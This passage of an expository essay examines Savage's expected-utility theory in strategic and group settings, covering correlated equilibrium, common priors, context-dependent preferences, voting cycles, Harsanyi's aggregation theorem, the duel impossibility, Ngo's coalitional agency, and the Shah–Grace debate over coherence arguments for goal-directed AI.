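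Gintis and Helbing say that when acts affect states, the expected utility theorem still holds if we read the agent's probabilities as conditional. They cite the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose theory of "if" sentences inspired the causal formula, but it is Jeffrey's formula that uses conditional probabilities. For most social choices the difference between the two formulas doesn't matter. With a reliable predictor, however, knowing that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't tell us which boxes it will take. Savage's axioms don't settle the question, because they apply only after someone has drawn up the table of acts, states and outcomes.

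### Two people who fail to meet

An agent that needs to know what another person will do must consider what that person believes, even if nobody can observe or predict anyone else. Gintis and Helbing use the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which Bob and Alice want to spend the evening together but must each choose a venue without consulting the other. Bob prefers the match and Alice prefers the film. In each cell, Bob's utility comes first.

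| | Alice goes to the match | Alice goes to the film |
|---|---|---|
| Bob goes to the match | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bob goes to the film | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose Bob thinks that Alice is equally likely to go to the match or the film. The match is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to him and the film ½ × 1 = ½, so he goes to the match. If Alice thinks the same about him, she goes to the film, and both get 0. They also get 0 if each is certain that the other will choose their own favourite, because then Bob goes to the film and Alice to the match. In both cases they maximise expected utility and satisfy every axiom that applies to them.

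A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only his or her own. This game has three. Both go to the match, or both go to the film, or each chooses at random and goes to his or her favourite with probability 2/3. (Gintis and Helbing print 1/3, but their payoffs require 2/3.) In the random equilibrium, they miss each other with probability

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac59,$$

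and each has an expected utility of only 2/3.

They do much better with a signal that both can see. Suppose they know a custom of going to the match on even-numbered days and to the film on odd-numbered ones. If Alice follows it, Bob does best by following it too, and vice versa. They then always meet, and each averages (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2. This is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Something outside the game suggests a move to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the suggestion as long as the others follow theirs. Gintis and Helbing think that many social norms work this way.

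The suggestions can be private. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives the example of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, he gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. Suppose a device chooses with equal probability whether both drivers should swerve, only the first or only the second, and tells each driver only whether he should swerve or go straight. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so he obeys. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 to him and going straight is worth ½ × 7 = 3.5, so he obeys too. Each driver averages 5, more than the 4.5 they would get by tossing a coin in public to decide who swerves.

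### How much rationality a game needs

The custom and the device solve the problem by giving people matching beliefs. It is controversial whether rationality alone could do the same.

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, side with Savage. On their view, a player needs a probability for what the others will do, and many distinctions in ordinary game theory, such as the one between two players and many, seem unimportant. Whether people play once or repeatedly matters more, presumably because repeated play provides evidence about the opponent. The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this approach discards valuable information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

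That information helps in some games, because a player can rule out a rational opponent's dominated moves, but it doesn't help Bob. He can go to the match because he expects Alice to go there, and he can expect that because he thinks she expects him to go there, and so on without end. Alice can justify going to the film in the same way, and neither has made a mistake. Game theorists call a choice rationalisable if a chain of beliefs like this supports it. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) show in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* that what follows from common knowledge of rationality is a version of this condition that allows beliefs about several opponents to be correlated. Rationality is common knowledge when everyone knows that the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

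Aumann reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming more. He includes every player's choice in the description of the state and assumes that all players start with the same probabilities and differ only in the information they receive. If each player then maximises expected utility, and this is common knowledge, their choices form a correlated equilibrium.

Aumann's model makes an agent's own choice part of the state, which seems odd because Savage's agent can choose any act in any state. Aumann answers that the model takes the view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will do. To test whether Bob is rational, the observer asks what Bob would have got by going elsewhere while Alice's choice stayed the same. The causal formula uses the same counterfactual. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, objects that an essential condition for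 this kind of rationality fails in every game with imperfect information.

The assumption of shared starting probabilities has attracted more criticism. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls it controversial and notes that Aumann's result depends on it. Aumann argues that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Sugden replies that the evidence may not determine a single rational belief, and that Savage explicitly allowed two reasonable people with the same evidence to disagree. I think Sugden is right, and without the assumption Bob and Alice can still miss each other.

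Sugden goes further and calls it "a fundamental error" to treat a rational opponent's actions like states of nature. A forecaster who gives a probability of rain can point to records and a theory of the weather. If Bob knows only that Alice is rational, he can predict her choice only from her beliefs about him, which depend on her beliefs about his beliefs, and so on, without ever reaching any evidence. In one of Sugden's examples, two people in separate rooms each press a red or a white key. They win £10 each if both press red, £100 each if both press white, and nothing otherwise. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't imply that they will press white, even though it seems the obvious choice, because each should press red if he expects the other to. Sugden suggests that the advice to press white makes sense when we give it to them as a team.

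His version of the centipede game links the difficulty to null events. A can stop the game at once, leaving both players with nothing, or pay £1 to give B £10. B can then stop, or pay £1 to give A £10. Finally, A can stop, or pay £1 to give B another £10. If both care only about their own money, A would stop at the end. Foreseeing this, B would stop with £10 rather than continue and end with £9. So A stops immediately, although both could have had £9.

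But A's reasoning depends on what B would do after an event that B was certain wouldn't happen. If A continues, B may conclude that A is irrational. If B then thinks A is more than 10% likely to pay again at the end, B should also continue, and A was right to pay the first £1. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what B should believe after a null event, so Savage's theory can't determine what A should expect.

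Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, argues that two of the least controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with elementary principles of game theory, and attributes the conflict to the framework's division of the world into states and acts. Mariotti (1997), in *Decisions in games*, also doubts that Savage's axioms can justify the use of subjective probabilities in games. Grant, Meneghel and Tourky, in *Savage Games*, do construct games within Savage's framework, without assuming any probabilities, and keep versions of the sure-thing principle and P6. However, their players' preferences depend on the state, so we can't assume that their choices reveal a unique probability.

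An observer who knows Bob's and Alice's utilities, and knows that both obey the axioms, still can't predict whether they will meet. The observer also needs evidence about their beliefs, such as how they have behaved before or what the local custom is. None of this shows that Bob violates an axiom.

### The last apple

A custom can also change what people want. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, because it would be rude to take the last one. When there are two, he takes an apple. Adding a second apple therefore makes him choose the first apple over nothing.

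The guest violates what Gintis and Helbing call independence from irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Savage has no separate axiom of this kind, because his axioms concern preferences between pairs of acts. But anyone who uses a person's choices between pairs to predict a choice from a larger set assumes this condition. When either apple is the only one on offer, the guest prefers to take nothing, so an observer who made this assumption would wrongly expect him to take nothing from the full basket.

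Gintis and Helbing's diner, who orders fish only where the menu also lists lobster, is easier to account for, because the menu changes only her beliefs about the fish. For the guest, the second apple changes what taking an apple means but gives no information about the first apple.

Gintis and Helbing let utility depend on the action as well as the outcome. Suppose an apple is worth 3 to the guest, nothing is worth 0, and being rude lowers his utility by 5. Taking the last apple is then worth −2 and taking one of two is worth 3, so he maximises utility both when he leaves the last apple and when he takes one of two. They prefer this to treating politeness as an unbreakable rule, because people break almost every norm under some conditions. If he had missed lunch and an apple were worth 8, he would take the last one.

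This explains the guest's behaviour, but "an apple, taken when it was the last" describes the choice as well as the result. Sugden's argument about regret rules it out as a consequence in Savage's framework, because nobody could offer the guest the last apple from a basket that still has another in it. We must therefore either drop some of the acts that Savage's proof uses or find another proof.

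Gintis and Helbing think the axioms hold if preferences can depend on time, circumstances and social context. They state four conditions for this setting and call only one problematic, a version of P4 that rules out wishful thinking. Their example is a man who knows that an unapproved treatment is a scam, then changes his mind when he catches a disease that has no conventional cure. His belief depends on what he stands to gain, so his bets don't reveal a stable probability.

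They are too optimistic about the other conditions. They assume finitely many states and leave out what they call "a few uninteresting mathematical details". The gambler who bet on five horses meets the conditions they list, yet no assignment of probabilities fits his bets, so the missing details must include something like P6.

We can still make some predictions when choices depend on context. Etiquette is public, so we can learn that taking the last apple is rude without watching this guest, and then predict what he will do with pears or cakes.

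### Asking other people

Savage's agent has its own probabilities, and the theory doesn't say where they come from. Gintis and Helbing point out that people get much of their information from others, and suggest a simple model. A person who faces a decision asks one of his contacts who has certain traits, such as a particular job or experience. The probability that he chooses correctly is

$$p = aq+(1-a)q^*.$$

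Here *a* is the proportion of his contacts who have the traits, *q* is the probability that such a contact knows the right answer, and *q*\* is his chance of choosing correctly without help. Being more selective raises *q* but lowers *a*.

Suppose a man with 100 contacts wants to find a good doctor for his child, and would have a 20% chance of choosing well on his own.

| Whom he asks | *a* | *q* | *p* |
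|---|---|---|---|
| Any parent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 |
| A parent who lives nearby | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 |
| A parent whose child had the same illness | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 |

He does best by being moderately selective. The formula slightly understates his chances, because it leaves out the possibility that he chooses well when his contact doesn't know the answer. If he can still guess in that case, the figures become 0.44, 0.456 and 0.272, in the same order.

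This is consistent with Savage's theory, because a contact's answer is evidence, and the man can use Bayes' rule if he has probabilities for how well informed his contacts are. The rule becomes difficult to apply when several friends agree, because they may all be repeating the same rumour. To weigh their answers, he needs beliefs about who talks to whom, so the states must describe the network of contacts as well as the doctors.

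Gintis and Helbing also say that people choose contacts who resemble them and then adjust their tastes to match. This changes their utilities, which Savage's theory takes as given. A person whose tastes follow his friends' can satisfy the axioms every day, but the utilities we infer from his choices this year may not fit his choices after he moves to another town.

### When it pays to be difficult

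Other agents also respond to what they believe about someone's character. Suppose Ann proposes how to divide $10 with Ben, in whole dollars. If Ben refuses, neither gets anything. If he cares only about money, he will accept $1. Ann knows this, offers $1 and keeps $9.

Now suppose Ben dislikes getting less than Ann, and each dollar of difference bothers him as much as losing a dollar. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to him, so he refuses it. An offer of $4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so he accepts it. If Ann knows this, she offers $4, and Ben ends up with more money than he would if he cared only about money.

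Ben gains only if Ann believes he would refuse. If she gives probability *r* to his being resentful and otherwise expects him to accept anything, offering $4 leaves her with $6 for certain, while offering $1 gives her 9(1 − *r*) on average. She offers $4 if *r* is above one third. But people who would accept $1 then have a reason to pretend to be resentful. If too many succeed, *r* falls below one third, Ann offers $1, and the people who really are resentful refuse it and get nothing.

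The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve as commitments because their outward signs are hard to fake. Sugden likewise observes that our bodies send many signals we haven't consciously chosen, so our intentions are partly visible.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalised the effect in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007). They consider players who maximise something slightly different from their real payoffs, and whose opponents can see this. In almost every game, and for almost every family of such distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player because of how the others respond. Selection for real payoffs therefore doesn't eliminate the distortions, and this can remain true when opponents observe preferences imperfectly. Competition among such players may produce expected-utility maximisers, but we can't infer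 their utilities from what helps them survive.

Ben fits Savage's theory because "$3 for Ben and $7 for Ann" is an ordinary consequence, which can be described without saying how the division came about. He would fit less easily if he resented Ann's *choice* of a stingy offer but would have accepted the same division from a coin toss.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Sugden discusses, is harder to fit in. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight on Monday, intends to drink a toxin on Tuesday afternoon. The toxin causes a day of severe nausea but no lasting harm. A panel of psychologists can tell almost perfectly whether someone has the intention, and the winner keeps the money even if she doesn't drink. Rachael, who considers only the consequences of her acts, knows that on Tuesday she will have no reason to drink, so she can't form the intention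 and gets nothing. Irene thinks that having decided to do something is a good enough reason to do it, so she forms the intention, wins the million and drinks the toxin.

As in Newcomb's problem, the money goes to people with a certain disposition, and the act that shows the disposition gains them nothing further. Sugden considers whether we could explain Irene's choice by changing her utilities. She doesn't like nausea, so we would have to assign utility to "nausea, as a result of keeping a resolution". That consequence refers to an earlier choice, so it has the same defect as "an apple, taken when it was the last". Anyone who knows what Irene has resolved to do can still easily predict what she will do.

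## Agents made of several parts

Families, companies and nations consist of people with their own preferences, and some writers also describe a single person as a collection of competing interests. Even if every part satisfies the axioms, the whole may violate them, depending on how the parts reach a decision.

### A vote that goes in a circle

Three partners in a firm have to choose an office.

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
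|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | city centre | riverside | suburb |
| Eve | riverside | suburb | city centre |
| Fay | suburb | city centre | riverside |

Dan and Fay prefer the centre to the riverside and outvote Eve. Dan and Eve prefer the riverside to the suburb and outvote Fay. Eve and Fay prefer the suburb to the centre and outvote Dan. Each partner has complete and transitive preferences, but the firm's preferences form a cycle.

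The firm still satisfies P2 if each partner does. If two acts yield the same outcomes in some states, changing those outcomes in the same way for both acts changes nobody's vote, so it can't change the result. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (2019) studies preferences that satisfy independence but may lack transitivity or completeness, and notes that a decision-maker made up of several people routinely violates transitivity.

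Which office the firm ends up with depends on the order of the votes. If the partners first vote on the centre against the riverside, and then on the winner against the suburb, they move to the suburb. Dan can get the centre by proposing that they start with the riverside against the suburb. An observer who knows all three rankings therefore can't predict the firm's choice without also knowing the order of the votes.

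Such cycles may be rare. Three people can rank three options in 6³ = 216 ways, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. Cycles can't occur when the options lie on a line, as amounts of rent do, and each partner likes an amount less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. The middle partner's ideal then beats every other amount.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

A group can avoid cycles by preferring one option to another only when nobody objects. If every member finds *f* at least as good as *g*, and *g* at least as good as *h*, then every member finds *f* at least as good as *h*, so the group's preferences are transitive. But they are incomplete whenever the members disagree, as the three partners do about every pair of offices.

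In 2019, John Wentworth used unanimous committees to model agents with incomplete preferences. In one of his examples, a committee orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni.

| Pizza | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
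| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will exchange a plain pizza for any of the others, and any of the others for one with both toppings. But it won't exchange pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, so it keeps whichever it has. (The rule doesn't determine what the committee orders if it has no pizza yet and can choose only between those two.)

Wentworth also showed the converse. If an agent has transitive preferences without cycles over a finite list of options, we can construct a committee with the same preferences. Each member scores every option, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when no member scores it lower and at least one scores it higher. The order dimension is the smallest number of members that makes this possible.

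He applied this to markets, where people trade only when both sides gain. In a town with a fixed stock of bread and wine, bread is expensive while people who love bread have most of the money, and wine becomes expensive if the money passes to people who love wine. The town may therefore accept a trade with outsiders at one time and reject it at another, even though its total stock is the same. No utility function over the total stock fits this behaviour, because the behaviour also depends on how wealth is distributed. The townspeople won't give their wealth to one another, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another.

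A person's preferences may depend on history in a similar way. Wentworth imagined someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He suggested that people behave roughly like committees of utility maximisers whose members negotiate over every decision. A reader objected that if every set of preferences without cycles fits some committee, a good fit is no evidence that the mind has parts. The objection seems right about the mathematics, though Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is already a serious restriction. He also conjectured that evolution would find efficient behaviour more easily in a system built this way, because changing one part wouldn't create a cycle. As far as I know, nobody has tested this conjecture.

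Wentworth later argued that committee members would make contracts that complete the group's preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* applies this argument to financial markets. Economists say that a market has a representative agent when a single utility function describes its combined behaviour, and most deny that real markets have one. Wentworth and Lorell reply that traders must then be missing contracts that would benefit them all, and that someone could charge for arranging them. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker holds that competition stops anyone from pumping resources out of a market but provides no similar reason for the market's behaviour to stop depending on its history. The other answers that avoiding missed free gains would be such a reason. The gains from these contracts would have to exceed the cost of negotiating and enforcing them, which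 may explain why real markets remain incomplete.

### A weighted sum

Majority rule can violate transitivity, and unanimity usually violates completeness. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed what a group must do to satisfy both, along with the other axioms of expected utility. His theorem concerns lotteries with known probabilities, so the members can't disagree about the odds. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state its assumptions:

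- Each member's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The group's preferences among the same lotteries also satisfy them.
- The group respects unanimity. It is indifferent between two lotteries if every member is, and it prefers the first if at least one member does and nobody prefers the second.

If $U_i$ is the utility of member *i* and *W* is the utility of the group, there are positive weights $a_i$ and a constant *b* such that, for every lottery *p*,

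$$W(p)=a_1U_1(p)+\dots+a_nU_n(p)+b.$$

An example with two members shows why. Say that doing nothing has utility 0 for Dan, for Eve and for the group. Plan A is worth 10 to Dan and 0 to Eve, plan B is worth 0 to Dan and 10 to Eve, and the group gives plan A a utility of 6 and plan B a utility of 4. A third plan is worth 3 to Dan and 2 to Eve. They would both be equally happy with a lottery that has a 30% chance of plan A, a 20% chance of plan B and a 50% chance of nothing. The group must then be indifferent too, so the third plan's utility for the group is

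$$0.3\times 6+0.2\times 4 = 2.6 = 0.6\times 3+0.4\times 2.$$

The same argument works for any other plan, always with a weight of 0.6 for Dan and 0.4 for Eve.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. We can multiply Dan's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten without changing any of the group's choices. Harsanyi regarded his result as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities describe how people choose among gambles, which may not reflect how much they gain. The dispute matters for ethics, but an observer who knows the weights can predict the group's choices without settling it.

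A more serious limitation for prediction is that Harsanyi assumed that the group satisfies the axioms, so his theorem gives us no reason to think that a particular committee does.

### The duel

Unanimity can mislead a group whose members disagree about probabilities. Two men are considering a duel, and each believes that he would win with probability 0.9. Winning has utility 1, losing has utility −5, and not fighting has utility 0. Each man's expected utility is

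$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-5)=0.4,$$

so both want to fight. But one of them will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. If the group maximises the sum of their utilities, the duel is worse than no duel in every state. A group that respects their unanimous wish therefore chooses a dominated act.

In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that if a group combines its members' probabilities into one probability and, separately, their utilities into one utility, and always respects its members' unanimous preferences, then a single member must determine the group's probabilities.

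The economist Philippe Mongin proved a related result within Savage's framework in 1995. Suppose two people have different utility functions but rank at least one pair of acts the same way. If they and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, and the group respects unanimity, then the two people must assign the same probabilities to events.

The duellists show how the contradiction arises. Let an act yield *x* if the first man wins and *y* if the second does. By reasoning like Harsanyi's, a group that respects unanimity has to add up the men's expected utilities, with some weights. With equal weights, this gives

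$$\bigl[0.9\,u_1(x)+0.1\,u_2(x)\bigr]+\bigl[0.1\,u_1(y)+0.9\,u_2(y)\bigr].$$

To fit Savage's formula, each bracket must equal the same group utility multiplied by the probability of its state. But the first bracket gives the first man nine times as much weight as the second man, and the second bracket does the reverse. The group would rather give a prize to whichever man wins, so its ranking of consequences depends on the state, like the picnicker's. Other weights don't remove the conflict, because the first man's weight relative to the second's is always 81 times as large if he wins as if he loses.

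If the two men had the same probabilities, we could factor them out, leaving Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they had the same utilities and different probabilities, the group could use a weighted average of their probabilities. Mongin and Pivato add that some other combinations are possible with more than two members.

### Ways around the impossibility

Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if the group gives up P2 and keeps only the weaker condition that an act with a better consequence in every state is better. Groups that weight risks as Buchak proposes satisfy this condition, which the duel violates, so they have the same difficulty.

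Giving up P3 and P4 solves the problem, because the group can then care more about each man in the state he considers likely. Andrew Critch has proposed something similar for agents that join forces while disagreeing about the future. The agents bet their influence on the disagreement, and whoever predicts well gains more control. Mongin and Pivato think dropping P3 and P4 gives up too much, because the group's choices no longer reveal a unique probability. We could still predict those choices from the members' beliefs and weights, but such a group would hold the duel.

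The remaining possibility is to limit unanimity. Each duellist wants to fight because he expects the other to lose, so Mongin calls their agreement spurious. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should respect unanimous preferences only between acts whose consequences depend on events to which all members give the same probability. They proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probability a weighted average of their probabilities. The duellists disagree about who will win, so the group may ignore their preference. With equal weights, the duel's expected utility for the group is −4, so the group forbids it.

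Mongin and Pivato found a case where this rule gives the wrong result. For example, two doctors might have a patient with one of three diseases. One doctor's test has ruled out the third disease, and the other's has ruled out the first.

| | First disease | Second disease | Third disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors, before the tests | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| First doctor, after her test | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
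| Second doctor, after his test | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

One drug cures the first and third diseases, and another cures only the second. Both doctors give the first drug a 96% chance of success and the other a 4% chance. Since they agree on those probabilities, the rule requires the group to respect their preference for the first drug. But the two tests together show that the patient has the second disease. The doctors would choose correctly if they told each other their results, so to predict their decision, an observer has to know what they have shared as well as what each believes.

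We might instead respect unanimous preferences only when they concern final consequences, not uncertain acts. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that a consequence in one description of a problem is an uncertain act in a more detailed one. They describe a group that switches back and forth between two options as the description becomes more detailed. This is Savage's small-worlds problem, with the added difficulty that the members must agree on when to stop adding detail.

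### Should a fair group toss a coin?

In 1967 the American economist Peter Diamond raised an objection to Harsanyi's theorem that applies even when everyone assigns the same probabilities. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally. It can give the kidney to Alan or toss a coin between Alan and Beth.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Alan | Alan 1, Beth 0 | Alan 1, Beth 0 |
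| Toss a coin | Alan 1, Beth 0 | Alan 0, Beth 1 |

The utilities add up to 1 in every cell, so a hospital that weights the patients equally is indifferent. Diamond thought it should toss the coin, because this gives Beth a "fair shake". Changing the weights would not make the toss better than both sure allocations, because its value is the average of theirs. Machina's mother, who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, has the same preference.

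Harsanyi answered that a group is not exempt from the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen pointed out that this begs the question, because the example is meant to test those standards. Harsanyi also argued that Alan and Beth had already taken part in a "great lottery of life", which determined who each of them would be, so a further coin toss would not make the choice fairer. I doubt this would satisfy Beth, who has no chance of the kidney unless the hospital tosses the coin.

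A more common reply is to include fairness in the description of the consequence. "Alan gets the kidney after a fair draw" is better than "Alan gets the kidney because the hospital picked him", so a hospital that prefers the draw can maximise expected utility. But this description has the same defect as "an apple, taken when it was the last", because there can be no fair draw that Alan is certain to win. We may still be able to use it to predict the hospital's choices well if we know which procedures the staff consider fair.

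A group that cares about fairness also has to decide whether to compare people's prospects or their results. In an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1. Under another, a coin toss decides who gets 4 and who gets 0. The coin toss gives both people an expected utility of 2, but the results are always more unequal than under the first policy.

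Caring about results can even lead a group to overrule a unanimous preference when its members agree about the odds. Mongin and Pivato compare two coin tosses between two people. In the first, the loser gets a utility of 9 and the winner 81, so each person expects 45. In the second, the loser gets 25 and the winner 64, so each expects 44.5. Both people therefore prefer the first. Suppose the group adds up the square roots of their utilities, which gives more weight to whoever has less. It scores the first toss at 3 + 9 = 12 and the second at 5 + 8 = 13, so it chooses the second. The group can rank its options consistently, but it doesn't satisfy Harsanyi's third assumption.

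### Is a person one agent?

These arguments treat people as the parts and ask whether the group is an agent. Ross (2006), in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, doubts that the analysis should start with people. On his reading of economic theory, any kind of thing is an agent for as long as it satisfies a small set of consistency axioms. His standard example is an insect, because a single set of preferences can describe it for its whole life. He thinks people resemble countries more than insects because they reverse their preferences so often.

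Every evening a man sets his alarm for six, and every morning he switches it off. We can describe him as one inconsistent agent, or as an evening agent and a morning agent that are each consistent but want different things. Ross would model him as a community whose members bargain with one another. If he contradicted himself in everything he did, Ross would stop treating him as an agent, since we would have no evidence that he was pursuing any goal.

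If we define agents this way, they satisfy the axioms by definition. But it is then hard to know how long each agent will last. For example, someone who watches the man only in the evening will wrongly expect him to get up at six.

Ross also offers an explanation for why people are as consistent as they are. He describes a self as a story about a person that makes his behaviour easier for him and others to predict. Other people help write this story and penalise someone whose story stops making sense. This gives people a reason to be consistent that doesn't depend on money pumps or natural selection. The reason probably matters most when others are watching, and it supports keeping promises more clearly than it supports P2.

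Wilcox (2008), in *Against Simplicity and Cognitive Individualism*, agrees that the individual human is not obviously the agent that economics should study. Economists already divide firms into owners and managers, households into spouses, and people into patient and impatient selves. Wilcox suggests combining people into larger agents as well, much as biologists can treat a whole genotype as the agent that maximises expected utility.

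He draws on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on ships. A sailor who takes a bearing on a lighthouse learns only that the ship is somewhere along a line. Another sailor's bearing on a different landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two lines cross on the chart. The crew uses the chart to combine the sailors' evidence, which the two doctors failed to do with theirs. An observer can also look at the chart and listen to the crew's messages more easily than anyone can inspect the beliefs in a person's brain.

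Wilcox complains that economists who experiment on groups mostly use committees whose members have the same information and equal influence. Real groups usually divide the work, restrict who knows what and leave the final decision to a few people. These arrangements affect whether a group satisfies the axioms. The partners' cycle arose because all three had a vote. If a ship's captain makes every decision, the ship's preferences are as transitive as hers, even though she draws on the whole crew's evidence. Wilcox calls his general view a hunch and offers it as a proposal for research.

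### Ngo's coalitions

In 2025, Richard Ngo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, proposed replacing expected-utility maximisation with what he calls coalitional agency. On this view, an agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, and these may themselves consist of smaller agents. He had introduced the idea in *Coalitional agency* while considering why an AI's goals might not all merge into one simple goal as it becomes more intelligent.

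Part of his case is that Harsanyi's weighted sum is too inflexible. Alice and Bob each value every cake equally and want to merge into a single agent. That agent gives all the cakes to whichever of them has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, so a tiny bribe could decide who does. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to choose the weights, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement. Each of them could also gain by lying about their preferences.

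Ngo suggests that the parts agree on a procedure that gives none of them a reason to cheat. For example, if Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece, she has a reason to cut it evenly and he has a reason to take the piece he prefers. For more complicated agents, he suggests that the parts could bet on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out their plans, and vote on which results are good. They would bargain over these procedures instead of particular outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision they will face.

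Critics defended the weighted sum. If Alice and Bob value each extra cake as much as the last, each should be happy with an even chance of getting all the cakes. If each extra cake matters less than the last, so that *n* cakes are worth √*n*, then equal weights divide ten cakes into five each. More generally, two agents with the same beliefs would want a deal that no other deal would improve on for both of them, and any such deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. This argument gives the group a reason to maximise expected utility, which Harsanyi's theorem does not. Ngo replied that the argument relies on idealised bargaining, in which nobody lies or breaks a promise. It also relies on shared beliefs, which the duellists don't have.

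Others doubted that capable agents need to be coalitions. A chess program can play well by searching ahead and scoring positions with one fixed formula. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, some forming its float and others its stinging tentacles, but it catches prey like a single animal, and we can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. A critic also argued that coalitions are unstable, since the members might choose a leader at random and obey it. Ngo answered that this would usually be a bad deal for them. If two people share ten cakes and each values *n* cakes at √*n*, choosing a random leader who keeps everything gives each person an expected utility of about 1.58, compared with 2.24 from an equal split.

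Ngo accepts that coalitions and expected-utility maximisers would become alike if they could plan almost perfectly. He thinks coalitions are a better model of agents with limited abilities, because one part can object to another's clever plan without understanding it in detail. His argument seems plausible for companies and perhaps for people, but it doesn't show that every capable agent works this way.

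The proposal also lacks a finished mathematical theory. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that we have no good formal account of agents made of agents, and that such an account should describe the whole in the same terms as its parts. "I cut, you choose" does not meet that standard, because a rule for dividing cake has no beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo hopes that the odds in the internal betting market could serve as a coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals, but he describes the work as vague and tentative.

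## What a representation lets us predict

If an agent's choices fit Savage's formula, what it will do next depends on what its utility attaches to. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that if utility may attach to anything, the formula fits every possible agent and predicts nothing. He was criticising the coherence argument, whose supporters often conclude that advanced machines will be dangerous. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out his reasoning and replies to it.

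### A robot that only twitches

Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. It isn't goal-directed, which for Grace means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Let *h* be the whole history of the world so far, and let *π*(*h*) be the movement that the robot in fact makes after *h*. We can give it the utility function

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

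The robot gets 1 at every moment and would get less if it ever moved differently, so it maximises utility. Nobody can exploit it, since on this description it never gives up anything it wants. The same construction works for a chess champion or a stone. If we know only that an agent maximises some function of this kind, we can't tell whether it will play chess, gather resources or lie on the floor.

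Redescribing outcomes can remove any cycle of preferences, and Shah's construction extends this to any behaviour. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Like Mr S, the traveller ends up where she started with less money, but she may have wanted a few days in Paris.

An observer can't write down the robot's utility function without already knowing what the robot would do after every possible history, so the function adds nothing to his predictions. The function also doesn't fit Savage's framework, since "twitched left after history *h*" has the same defect as the dinner guest's "an apple, taken when it was the last". But an observer who only wants a utility function that matches the robot's behaviour doesn't need Savage's proof. Shah is therefore right that we can't infer a machine's goals just from the fact that it maximises something.

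### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that predictions depend on what is probable, not on what is logically possible. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it might make some kinds of behaviour much more common than others.

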